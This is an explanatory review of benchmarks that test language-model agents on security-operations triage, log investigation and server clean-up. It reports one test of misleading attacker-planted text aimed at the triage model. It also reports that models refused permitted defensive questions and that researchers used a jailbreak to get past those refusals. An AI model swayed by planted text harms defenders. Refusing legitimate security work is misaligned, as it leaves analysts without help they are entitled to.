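Most of the missed attacks never reached the language model, so a better model would not have caught them. In the first three simulations, the earlier stages failed to detect 82 of the 209 attacks. They did especially badly on the ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the detection rules. The full system kept only 17 per cent of those attacks, compared with 88 per cent of attacks of the types used for tuning.

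Canale also tested misleading text in fields that attackers control. Fixed instructions to the model rarely worked, but plausible false explanations sometimes did, especially when the attacker could try again after seeing the verdict. The full system missed none of the seven attacks tested this way. In two of them the model closed the alert the attacker targeted, but each attack also raised an alert the attacker could not influence. Seven cases are too few to show that the defence is reliable.

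The figure of 5.8 false positives a day also understates the analysts' workload. In the first three simulations, about 124 alerts a day still reached them. Most were about real attacks, because the simulated company suffers almost 50 attacks a day. A real company of 200 people would have far fewer attacks, and its analysts would spend a larger share of their time on false alarms.

The simulation also favours the system because every log is available and the records linking people to their devices are complete. Canale then tested the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contain a known mock attack. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, the detectors raised only one correct alert, covering 19 of the 169 attack cases. These records came from a single source, so the system had little to combine.

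### Why the two studies differ

The headline figures measure different things. Begimher and colleagues report the share of attacks that an agent recognises once it has a case. Canale's 61 and 57 per cent also count attacks that never produced an alert. A closer comparison counts only the attacks and false positives that reached the triage stage.

| System | Attacks kept | False positives removed |
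|---|---|---|
| AWS agent | 97% | 73% |
| Flash-lite, no limits | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 4, no limits | 69% | 90% |
| Canale's full system, first simulations | 100% | 67% |
| Canale's full system, fresh simulations | 97% | 71% |

On this comparison, the AWS agent and Canale's full system made nearly the same trade-off. Both kept almost all the attacks and let through more than a quarter of the false positives. The models without limits removed more false positives but lost many more attacks. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the cases differed and most of the attacks in Canale's system bypassed the model. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement comes from how readily each system closes an alert.

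The AWS agent could search for more information, while Canale's models usually had to judge a prepared selection of events. Search tools probably explain only part of the gap, because Gemini 4 still missed 9 attacks with them, compared with 12 without. The harmless cases in SIR-Bench may also have been easier to settle, because the team designed them to have clear evidence of an innocent explanation.

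Attacks made up 60 per cent of the cases in SIR-Bench and 57 per cent of the alerts in Canale's first test, so the proportion of attacks does not explain the difference.

The AIDA tests by Tsegai and colleagues support the idea that the standard for closing an alert matters more than the ability to search. The five single-agent methods had the same search tools as AIDA, but each dismissed 40 to 70 per cent of the attack alerts, often after a search that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something.

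AIDA must find positive evidence of harmless activity, or investigate thoroughly, before dismissing an alert. It made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14 per cent for the other agents, but about 95 per cent of the alerts it sent were real.

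AIDA differed from the other agents in several ways, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole improvement. The test was also narrow, since 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. AIDA missed all three alerts about another kind of scan, but three alerts are too few to judge how well its standard works on less common attacks.

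## Investigating raw logs through a chain of linked questions

After triage, an investigator has to work out how the intruder got in, which machines they reached and how they could return. These questions are linked, since each answer depends on earlier ones.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, a March 2026 paper from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, tests 11 models on such questions. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 25 incidents with 229 questions in total, plus 135 separate alerts for triage. The evidence is recorded network traffic in eight incidents, copies of a computer's memory in seven and malicious files in six. The other four involve material such as phishing emails and server logs.

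### How the agent works through an incident

The incidents come from training sites for defenders, where the questions often reveal part of the answer. For example, an investigator who is asked which address carried out the port scan learns that there was one. (In a port scan, a machine tries many of another machine's network ports to find services it could attack.) The researchers rewrote the question to ask first whether the traffic contains evidence of a scan. They also replaced the names of companies, people and files to make a model less likely to recognise an incident from its training data.

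The agent takes the questions one at a time and works on each in a ReAct loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model a description of the incident, the names of the evidence files, some suggested tools and one question.
2. The model proposes a command, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated Linux machine, where the model can also install other tools.
3. A second call to the same model summarises the output, keeping what bears on the question. If the output is very long, the scaffold splits it into segments, and the model reads each one together with its summary of the previous segments.
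4. The model continues until it answers, gives up or runs out of steps. The scaffold then moves on to the next question.

The table shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly per incident. The averages for each evidence type and difficulty level combine the paper's more detailed results.

| Model | Incidents solved (of 25) | All | Memory | Malware | Network | Other | Easy | Medium | Hard |
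|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 82 | 79 | 74 | 88 | 84 | 88 | 81 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 81 | 76 | 76 | 88 | 80 | 89 | 80 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 69 | 81 | 80 | 68 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 58 | 57 | 59 | 51 | 73 | 71 | 51 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49 | 44 | 53 | 48 | 55 | 62 | 40 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 42 | 29 | 40 | 42 | 66 | 57 | 31 | 14 |
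| o3-mini | 1 | 41 | 24 | 35 | 53 | 57 | 53 | 31 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 33 | 24 | 36 | 27 | 53 | 45 | 23 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23 | 15 | 22 | 23 | 42 | 37 | 13 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 17 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 38 | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about four in five questions correctly but solved only 8 of the 25 incidents completely. Unlike in the IRCopilot test, every model did worse as the rated difficulty rose, though only three incidents were rated hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered all the questions on the hard network incident but only a third of those on the hard memory incident.

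The researchers also sorted the questions by attackers' aims. The four best models answered at least 90 per cent of the questions about reconnaissance, such as port scans. They did worse on questions about attackers' attempts to hide, which often involve scrambled code. GPT-4o answered 51 per cent of these questions, and the two newest models answered 74 per cent.

Some models' training data may have included solutions, so the researchers also tested two models on seven network challenges published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 37 per cent, which were 8 and 14 points below their SIABench scores for network traffic. The scores may have been lower because the new challenges were harder or because the models had memorised some SIABench answers. GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions on four even newer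 challenges.

The triage results were much better. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms. But the false alarms came from ordinary traffic in two public research datasets, which is probably easier to recognise as harmless than the emergency repairs and overnight backups in Canale's simulation.

### How one wrong answer spreads

One SIABench incident is a recording of traffic in which 10.251.96.4 scans the ports of 10.251.96.5. GPT-4o-mini, given the training site's original question, listed the conversations between machines and named the target, 10.251.96.5, as the scanner. It had looked at the volume of traffic instead of which machine was trying many ports.

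*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* does not follow this mistake into later questions, but its likely effects are easy to trace. Suppose the next question asks what the scanning machine did afterwards:

1. The agent searches for traffic sent by 10.251.96.5. It finds plenty, because the target replied to the scanner, so nothing looks wrong.
2. A later question asks whether the attacker uploaded any files. Uploads to the target travel in the opposite direction, so the agent finds none and answers no.
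3. Asked what to contain, the agent recommends isolating the victim and leaves the attacking machine connected.

Only the first answer involves a mistake in reading the evidence. The agent could carry out the later searches perfectly and still be wrong.

With the rewritten question, GPT-4o-mini counted connections by source, destination and port, and correctly named 10.251.96.4. Rewriting a question can also make it harder. Another question originally asked for the address of a PHP file, a type of web page, that the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the address by searching the computer's memory for ".php". When the rewritten question mentioned only "a file", removing a hint that a real investigator would not have, the model searched for programs and compressed archives instead and missed the address.

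In the paper's example of a dependent question, an agent that cannot extract a malicious PDF from recorded traffic cannot answer later questions about what the file contains. The missing file at least makes this failure visible, whereas an agent with the wrong address gets no such warning.

The researchers recorded how each model failed and ranked the main reasons. The percentages below are shares of all questions.

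| Model | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of steps | Main reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 8% | 63% | Repeating itself, wrong commands, hallucination |
| o3-mini | 58% | 1% | 0% | Shallow investigation, dependent questions, hallucination |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 26% | 0% | Dependent questions, shallow investigation, wrong commands |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 7% | 0% | Dependent questions, shallow investigation, wrong commands |
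| GPT-5 | 15% | 0% | 4% | Dependent questions, wrong commands |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 2% | 5% | Dependent questions, wrong commands |

Dependent questions are the top-ranked reason for failure for both of the newest models. This supports one explanation for the clustered failures in the IRCopilot test, that early mistakes spoil later steps. But the paper gives no counts for the reasons, so it does not show how much of the clustering this explains. The earlier cause of a dependent failure could be a wrong query, lost or diluted context, or a wrong theory of the attack, and each needs a different remedy.

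### Questions built from a graph of alerts

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Microsoft and university researchers, helps separate the causes because its designers varied the data and instructions. They simulated eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company with a working Microsoft cloud system. The logs fill 57 database tables, which an agent searches using SQL, a standard query language. The agent has to discover how the tables are organised while searching them.

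The questions come from a graph that links each alert to the entities it mentions (accounts, machines, addresses and files). Two alerts are connected if they share an entity. To write a question, the software picks two alerts and finds the shortest path between them. A language model then writes background from the first alert and asks about an entity attached to the last one. The method produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test.

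In the payroll case, the path might look like this:

foreign login → clerk's PC → administrator's login → administrator's account → large transfer → outside address

The question would describe the foreign login and ask where the data went. The correct answer, the outside address, scores 1. Otherwise, the agent gets partial credit for any intermediate findings in its submitted answer:

score = sum of 0.4ᵏ for each correct finding, where k is its distance from the answer in solution steps.

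If the solution has one step for each entity, naming the administrator's account would score 0.4 and naming the clerk's PC would score 0.16. An agent that named both but not the outside address would score 0.56. An agent that found everything but ran out of steps before submitting an answer would score 0.

GPT-4o, from May 2024, averaged 0.293, and o4-mini, from April 2025, averaged 0.368. The version of the paper published in 2026 adds newer models, including GPT-5.1 with 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.606. The best score is about twice GPT-4o's, and the two models were released within 18 months of each other. Because the scores include partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 61 per cent of the questions correctly.

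Microsoft (2025) also uses the benchmark to compare the performance and cost of models for its security products. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by Microsoft's competitor SentinelOne, calls the benchmark the cleanest example of an agentic benchmark for security operations, but describes its setting as a "Microsoft Snow Globe". A high score may not carry over to a SOC that uses other vendors' logs.

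### Wrong queries

In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o recovered from several bad queries while working on a question that began with a login from an anonymous address. The question asked for the identifier of an account involved in a suspicious inbox rule, a setting that processes email automatically.

1. GPT-4o searched a column called "Timestamp", which did not exist. The database returned an error, so the model looked up the correct name.
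2. It searched for a login at the exact second given in the question and found nothing. A search of the whole day produced a user's identifier.
3. It used that identifier to find an email, then an alert linked to the email.
4. The alert's evidence contained an account identifier, which GPT-4o submitted as its answer.

GPT-4o reached the correct answer in 16 steps, compared with two in the reference solution. But the alert it found was about a click on a malicious link, not an inbox rule, and its answer was right because the same account was involved in both. In another incident, the same shortcut could have led to the wrong person. *DiagChain* (2026), a later benchmark for reconstructing attacks, cites this kind of research in arguing that tests should score the use of evidence and types of failure as well as final answers.

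Models whose queries succeeded more often tended to have higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.86. Stronger models probably also reason better, so this does not prove that better queries caused the higher scores. Still, Wu and colleagues think the main difficulty is understanding the database well enough to write valid queries.

Instructions and examples help some models more than others. Advice to start from the alert tables raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.165 to 0.290 but GPT-4o's only from 0.260 to 0.273. Three worked examples raised GPT-4o's score to 0.354 but o3-mini's only from 0.219 to 0.250. These gains suggest that such guidance can supply some of the database knowledge a model lacks.

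Newer models also make fewer mistakes overall, but wrong commands are still among the main reasons GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fail. An error message helps an agent correct a query, but a valid query that misses the evidence produces no error, as happened when `net user` missed the hidden account.

### Lost and diluted context

In 2025, IRCopilot attributed only 12 of 174 failures to lost context. SIABench shows that context limits can still cause problems when an agent handles large files by itself. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded its context window when command output was summarised, but without that step GPT-4o did so in 11 of the 25 incidents and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.

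GPT-5 never exceeded its 400,000-token context window, which is about three times the size of GPT-4o's, but having room for the evidence did not ensure that the model used that evidence well.

| GPT-5's average score | Memory | Malware | Network | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time, with summaries | 76% | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Without summaries | 65% | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| All questions together | 62% | 61% | 75% | 69% |

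Removing the summaries lowered GPT-5's scores on memory and network traffic, where commands produce long output. It made little difference for malicious files and emails, which are shorter. GPT-5 did worse on every type of evidence when it answered all the questions in the continuous session. A longer context window therefore prevents overflow, but relevant facts can still get lost among irrelevant ones. Better filtering and narrower tasks reduce this problem.

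Wu and colleagues found a similar effect by changing which tables GPT-4o could search. Its average score was 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.459 with alerts alone and 0.213 with raw logs alone. Some of the gain from removing the raw logs is specific to the test, because the answers come from the alert tables. In a real incident, an intruder may do something important that raises no alert.

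The amount of data mattered less. When the researchers replaced each incident's own database (about 365,000 rows on average) with 44 days of logs (14.3 million rows), GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.260 to 0.248. The questions usually mention a time, so the agent could ignore most of the extra data. An investigator who does not know when the attack began could not narrow the search this way.

Ordinary software can also condense logs before a model reads them. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) converted system logs into short entries that each record who did what to which object, in one case reducing 1,229,728 lines to 5,198. The shorter format improved some models' results on every task, but not all models benefited, so a SOC would need to test it with its chosen model.

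### Wrong theories about the attack

The June 2026 study by Anand and colleagues also helps show how models interpret evidence, because the models receive a targeted stretch of log and do not have to search a database. Its benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios recorded on Windows and Linux machines, 15 of them entirely harmless. Five models had to decide whether an alert was real, or find persistence mechanisms, movement to other machines or data theft.

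Several models did well at finding data theft. On the other tasks, the models often reported harmless activity as an attack. Their explanations suggest that unusual names and large amounts of activity led to these false alarms. In the payroll case, such a model might report a nightly backup as another theft. When the models identified a real attack, they mostly explained it accurately. Since they also raised many false alarms, a convincing explanation of one finding is no reason to trust the others.

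On several tasks, smaller models matched or beat larger ones, finding at least as many real attacks with fewer false positives. Changing the instructions helped some models and made others worse. Neither a larger model nor a better prompt reliably prevents unusual activity from being treated as hostile.

A model can also settle on an incomplete theory too soon. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) removed the guiding questions. Agents had to search databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and report the exact time of every malicious event. A simulator created the attacks by combining recordings of 106 real attack procedures into larger campaigns and altering the times and names.

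Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models but found only 3.8 per cent of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every attacker tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other models reached it on none.

The low percentage overstates the problem in one respect, because a single action can produce many log records and an analyst does not need all of them to understand what happened. Missing whole tactics is more serious, since a responder could remove the intruder's program without learning that the intruder had also stolen a password.

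Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a larger version of the test with 11 models and a limit of 50 queries per hunt. Some models stopped before reaching the limit because they treated the hunt as complete. Fixing this requires something that prompts the agent to keep searching, such as a list of tactics it has not yet checked, rather than a longer context window.

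GPT-5 answered 81 per cent of SIABench's questions on average but found only 2.2 per cent of the malicious events in the larger hunting test. The tests are scored too differently to compare exactly, but the contrast suggests that much of the agent's success depends on someone else choosing the questions. Models have improved since these tests, so the hunting scores are probably out of date.

The benchmark comes from Simbian, a company that sells AI software for SOCs. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, who co-wrote the paper, attributes the results more to missing context and system design than to the models, according to SecurityBrief. He may be right, given how much filtering and instructions helped in the other studies, but his explanation also helps Simbian sell its product.

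### What extra steps and money buy

An agent needs enough steps to explore the logs. With a limit of 5 steps, o4-mini scored about 0.07 on ExCyTIn-Bench, compared with 0.37 when it had 25. Across the models tested, most of the improvement came by step 15. On SIABench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 4.5 steps on the questions it got right and 7 on those it got wrong, so a long investigation may be a sign that the agent is struggling.

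*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured the costs on Boss of the SOC, a public investigation exercise with 31 scored questions about two attacks on an invented company. Each model attempted the questions three times. Correct answers earn points, and a hint after each wrong answer reduces the points available. Each model's cost below covers all 93 attempts. The last column shows the score when the agents received only the questions, without logs or tools.

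| Model | Score | Cost | Tool calls | Score from questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $28.80 | 603 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $33.66 | 1,567 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | $44.29 | 1,357 | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $32.04 | 309 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | $29.66 | 1,867 | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $56.42 | 1,481 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 77.8% | $71.82 | 3,363 | not reported |
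| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | $43.50 | 4,450 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21 points higher than DeepSeek v4 Flash while making about 6 tool calls per attempt, compared with DeepSeek's 48. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt raised its score by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. Kassianik and colleagues explain that extra spending often pays for more searches after an agent has missed the important field or skipped a check.

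Allowing Claude Opus 4.8 to spend more than $0.80 per attempt raised its score by 18.8 points on attack exercises but only 2.6 points on the investigation. This difference fits Chismon's point that defenders, unlike attackers, often get no clear signal of success.

Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 0.354 to 0.563 by allowing up to three attempts and keeping the best, but a SOC would not know which attempt to keep. IRCopilot's five attempts have the same problem. The hunting test also shows poor returns on spending. According to Black Hat MEA, Claude Opus 4.6 found about three times as many malicious events as Gemini 3 Flash but cost $17.98 per run, compared with $0.19.

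The Boss of the SOC scores should be read with some caution. The exercise dates from 2017, and three of the models could earn about half the points without seeing any logs, probably because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.6 Terra's result is more informative because its score rose from 18 per cent without evidence to 92 per cent with it. But when Kassianik and colleagues later reran the three GPT-5.6 models, the scores fell by 12 to 14 points for reasons the researchers could not isolate, so small differences in the table mean little.

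Refusals can also interrupt an investigation. Claude Fable 5's safety rules affected 5 of its 93 attempts. GPT-5 treated some SIABench questions as violations of its rules. To complete the test, the researchers had to use a prompt that bypasses such rules (a jailbreak), which a SOC could hardly rely on during an incident.

For 23 of the 31 questions, Kassianik and colleagues also gave the agents correct findings from earlier in the case, so the agents did not have to build on their own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 eventually answered 96.8 per cent of the questions correctly, sometimes after hints. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, its chance of answering 31 linked questions without an error would be 0.968³¹, or about 36 per cent.

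## SecRespond: investigating and cleaning a compromised machine

Most of the agents in these investigation tests had questions to guide them, and none had to plan a repair. A responder investigating a compromised server usually starts with only a few alerts. They have to find everything the intruder changed, then work out how to undo those changes without breaking the server. *SecRespond*, a July 2026 benchmark from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tests both the investigation and the repair planning.

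### Ten servers and their silent traces

The researchers set up and broke into ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows. To make the set resemble real incidents, they first analysed the alerts and weaknesses recorded on 372 compromised cloud servers. Four of their attacks begin with an unsafe setting, such as a weak password, and four with a known software flaw. The attacks on all eight Linux servers install a program that mines cryptocurrency.

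They built each case in the same way:

1. They gave the server a real weakness and copied its disk while it was still clean.
2. They attacked it over the network instead of placing malicious files on the disk by hand, so the attack left its own traces.
3. They collected the alerts and scan results that a commercial security product produced.
4. They copied the disk again and turned the traces into a checklist, which security experts reviewed.

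Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attacker's actions raise an alert. The rest leave silent traces, which are changes to files and settings that no alert mentions.

The agent works on a separate machine with a read-only copy of the disk. It also receives the alerts and the results of two scans, one for known software vulnerabilities and one for unsafe settings. On some servers, these scans found nothing. The agent must write reports on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the unsafe settings, as well as a remediation plan and a record of its progress.

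Working from a disk copy makes some evidence easier to find. One intruder installs a rootkit, software that typically hides files from a running system's own tools but cannot hide them from another machine reading the disk. But the copy leaves out the server's memory, so the agent cannot see which programs were running.

### Scoring one checkpoint

The checklists contain 280 checkpoints, with 20 to 45 for each server. Each checkpoint can give up to three points for detection: one for finding the problem, one for citing specific evidence and one for linking it correctly to the attack. It can also give up to two points for planning, one for a correct fix and one for completeness, which includes checking that the fix worked and considering its side effects. Some checkpoints score only detection or only planning.

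On the SSH-Miner server, for example, the intruder guesses the administrator's password and installs a miner. To keep access, the intruder changes `.bashrc`, a script that runs when the administrator opens a command window. GPT-5.5 found the change and earned all three detection points. The three judges gave its plan a total of two out of six possible points, an average of 0.67 out of 2. The checkpoint therefore counts as 100 per cent in GPT-5.5's detection average and 33 per cent in its planning average.

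A plan that earns full marks might save a copy of the file as evidence, remove the intruder's addition, and open a new command window to confirm that nothing malicious starts. Claude Opus 4.7 received full marks for both detection and planning. Fifteen of the 23 models missed the change and scored zero on both.

The scoring rules also penalise hallucination and reckless advice. A report containing an invented file or vulnerability gets no detection points for that checkpoint. A plan that could destroy data or interrupt a service gets no planning points unless it includes a warning about the risk.

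The three LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also among the models tested. Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72 to 75 per cent of checkpoints. GPT-5.4 Pro was the strictest, and no judge noticeably favoured models from its own developer.

A security expert also graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's and judges' scores differed by an average of 0.15 points, with the judges slightly stricter. They were within one point of each other 98 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard for the planning score, which runs only from 0 to 2. Because only one expert took part, the check doesn't measure how much experts would disagree with one another.

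### Better at finding problems than at planning repairs

All 23 models ran in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold built for programming, with the same tools and instructions. The table shows 13 of them.

| Model | Detection | Planning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0% | 65.7% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | 23.7 |
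| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 17.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 75.6% | 58.8% | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 59.1% | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 72.5% | 40.7% | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.8% | 43.0% | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 23.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% | 19.5 |

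None of the 23 models fully solved any server, and all of them scored higher on detection than on planning. The average scores were 67.5 per cent for detection and 47.2 per cent for planning. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap. On a server attacked through a well-known flaw in the Log4j software, it scored 96.5 per cent for detection, the highest detection score on any server, but 33.3 per cent for planning.

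Newer models did not always score higher. Kimi K2.6 scored almost eight points lower on planning than its predecessor, K2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash on both measures. *SecRespond* gives one score for each model and server and doesn't show how much scores would vary between runs, so small differences may mean little. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, but none of the judges came from Alibaba.

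SecRespond groups the checkpoints by type and compares the agents' detection scores with those of a conventional scanner, which applies fixed rules to a copy of a disk. The scanner compares files with a database of known malware, checks program versions against lists of known flaws, and looks for unsafe settings and exposed passwords. It does not write remediation plans. In the table, the agents' scores are averages across all 23 models.

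| Type of checkpoint | Scanner, detection | Agents, detection | Agents, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's files, programs and addresses | 43.6% | 75.4% | 46.7% |
| Persistence mechanisms | 2.1% | 58.8% | 36.7% |
| Unsafe settings | 20.7% | 69.1% | 55.3% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 50.0% | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Quality of the investigation and response | – | 59.9% | 31.8% |

The agents outperformed the scanner most at finding persistence mechanisms. Many of these use ordinary operating system features, such as scheduled jobs and startup scripts, and contain nothing that matches a malware database. An agent can read a startup script and work out that it launches a miner. But the comparison favours the agents because they also received alerts, while the scanner had only the disk.

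The scanner still beat four of the 23 models at finding software vulnerabilities, which often requires only a list of program versions. A SOC could therefore use the scanner to find known flaws cheaply and an agent to examine what the scanner cannot interpret.

The agents did better than the scanner, but they found persistence mechanisms less reliably than they found the intruder's files and programs. This is a serious weakness in a clean-up.

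### Searching only where the alerts point

Two of the servers illustrate how much the agents depended on alerts. On SSH-Miner, an alert reported the mining program, and 20 of the 23 models earned full marks for detecting it. On Redis-RCE, no alert reported the miner, and only three models earned full marks, though most of the others got partial credit. The intruder on Redis-RCE had also forged the miner's timestamp, so the missing alert may not explain the whole difference.

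Agents rarely went on to search the rest of the machine. Several checklists include points for a full search for persistence mechanisms, but almost every model scored close to zero for this on SSH-Miner and another server, Docker-Escape. On a third server, the intruder left six ways to regain control. Most models found the scheduled job and the extra administrator account, both of which had raised alerts. Many missed less obvious changes, such as a program that gave administrator rights to anyone who ran it.

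Redis-RCE is among the easier servers, and its attack resembles the one on the practice machine Linux 1:

1. The server's Redis database accepts connections from anywhere without a password and runs with full administrator rights.
2. The intruder uses the database to add a login key to the administrator's account, then logs in and opens a connection back to their own machine.
3. They install a miner disguised as the process that Redis uses to save data.
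4. Besides the key, they leave a scheduled job, a script that runs at every remote login and another that runs when the server starts.

The agent receives two alerts, both about the connection in step 2. It receives none about the four persistence mechanisms, and the scans of software and settings report nothing.

Most models traced the attack to the open database, identified the unsafe Redis settings that had let the intruder in, and found the planted key and the startup script. They were much worse at finding weaknesses that the attack had not used. For instance, only Qwen3.7 Max and Qwen3.7 Plus reported that an account called "deploy" could run administrator commands without a password.

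Many of the plans closed the database to outsiders but left it running with administrator rights, so another flaw in Redis could again give an intruder control of the whole server. Few included a final check that the new settings worked. On this server, the models scored an average of 70 per cent for detection and 53 per cent for planning.

### A clean-up that would let the intruder back in

One of the hardest servers, RDP-Service-Abuse, resembles the payroll case. It runs Windows and accepts remote logins from the internet.

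1. The intruder tries common passwords on several accounts and gets in as "helpdesk", which has few rights.
2. The helpdesk account can change the settings of one Windows service, a program that runs in the background. This is a mistake in the service's permissions.
3. The intruder makes the service run a malicious script and restarts it. Windows then runs the script as SYSTEM, an account with almost complete control of the machine.
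4. With that control, the intruder adds a disguised service and a scheduled task, copies passwords from memory and starts sending signals to an outside server.

The agent receives seven alerts, mostly about the later steps. Evidence of the password guessing is in the Windows event logs on the disk, but no alert points to it.

Almost every model found the disguised service, the scheduled task, the stolen passwords and the outside server, but nearly all missed how the intruder got in and which permission the intruder abused. As a result, most plans removed the persistence mechanisms but left the weak password and the faulty permission in place, so an intruder could repeat the attack by the same route. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing both weaknesses.

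Part of the difficulty may have come from the tools. Windows stores event logs in a binary format, and the instructions suggested extracting readable text with a general-purpose command, which can lose the connection between a time, an account and an address. A dedicated log reader might have helped. But the evidence could still be found, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.5 per cent for detection on this server, compared with an average of 57.5 per cent.

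This failure is more harmful than the thin investigations behind some correct triage verdicts, because another analyst can add to an investigation after triage, but a remediation plan may be the last thing anyone reads before the server goes back into service.

### Stopping after the first fix

Plans were often incomplete even when the agent had found the problem. According to *SecRespond*, models usually began with a correct step, such as stopping a malicious program or deleting its file, but left out other necessary steps, such as changing stolen passwords, blocking the intruder's outgoing connection or confirming that the company's own software still ran.

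On Docker-Escape, for instance, the server also runs an ordinary business application, and the plans almost never included a check that it still worked after the clean-up. On the other Windows server, models found a malicious instruction that the intruder had planted in the database to run at each login, but they scored close to zero on planning its removal.

Fixes can also have side effects. One server let anyone use its administration page without logging in. Removing that access is necessary, but it could break legitimate programs that rely on it, and the models rarely mentioned this risk.

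The scoring makes some of these plans look worse than they are. A plan with every correct fix but no checks or warnings would lose the completeness point each time and score about 50 per cent. The average planning score was 47.2 per cent, so a low score does not necessarily mean that most of the advice was wrong. The main instructions asked for a structured plan in order of priority but did not tell the agents to include checks. Some models may have left them out for this reason, although an experienced responder would probably include them anyway.

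Missing checks cannot fully explain GPT-5.5's results. On SSH-Miner, it earned full detection marks for the mining program, but the three judges gave its plan for stopping the program a total of one point out of six. At least two of them therefore gave it no points, even for correctness. The plan may have been too vague, or the judges may have applied the penalty for risky advice.

### Written routines from human responders

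Agents may fail because they do not follow a thorough procedure, so the researchers tested whether giving them one would help. They used written routines based on an incident-response team's experience and taken from a commercial product already in use on customers' incidents. The routines describe how experts investigate a threat and organise repairs, and include templates for the reports and the remediation plan. They contain no checklist items or file locations from the ten servers.

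Some of the gains were very large:

- GPT-5.4's planning score on SSH-Miner rose from 26 to 83 per cent, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's score there without a routine.
- GPT-5.4 Pro gained 52 points on SSH-Miner and 45 on the server with the open administration page.
- Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68 to 88 per cent across the servers, and its planning score for removing them rose from 49 to 75 per cent.

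The routines did not include the answers, so GPT-5.4 must already have had much of the technical knowledge it needed. IRCopilot's results suggested the same about GPT-4o.

The templates complicate this explanation, because they may have helped the agents think of missing steps or only prompted them to write the kinds of statement that the judges reward. A template with a heading for verification would raise the completeness score even if the proposed check was poor. Claude Opus 4.7's improved detection of persistence mechanisms is stronger evidence of better work, because the model had to find more of them on the disk.

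The routines also made some results worse. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on a server with an unusually wide range of traces and by 11 points, from 91.2 per cent, on Docker-Escape. The researchers suggest that these servers contained traces outside the categories listed in the routine, and that the model stopped searching when it reached the end of the list.

Conventional playbooks have the same weakness. A language model can continue past the end of a list, but GLM-5.1 seems to have done only what was listed. A SOC that writes such routines could tell the agent to finish with an open search for anything the routine misses. It should also test each routine with the model it plans to use, because GLM-5.1 improved elsewhere with the same instructions.

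### A refusal during defensive work

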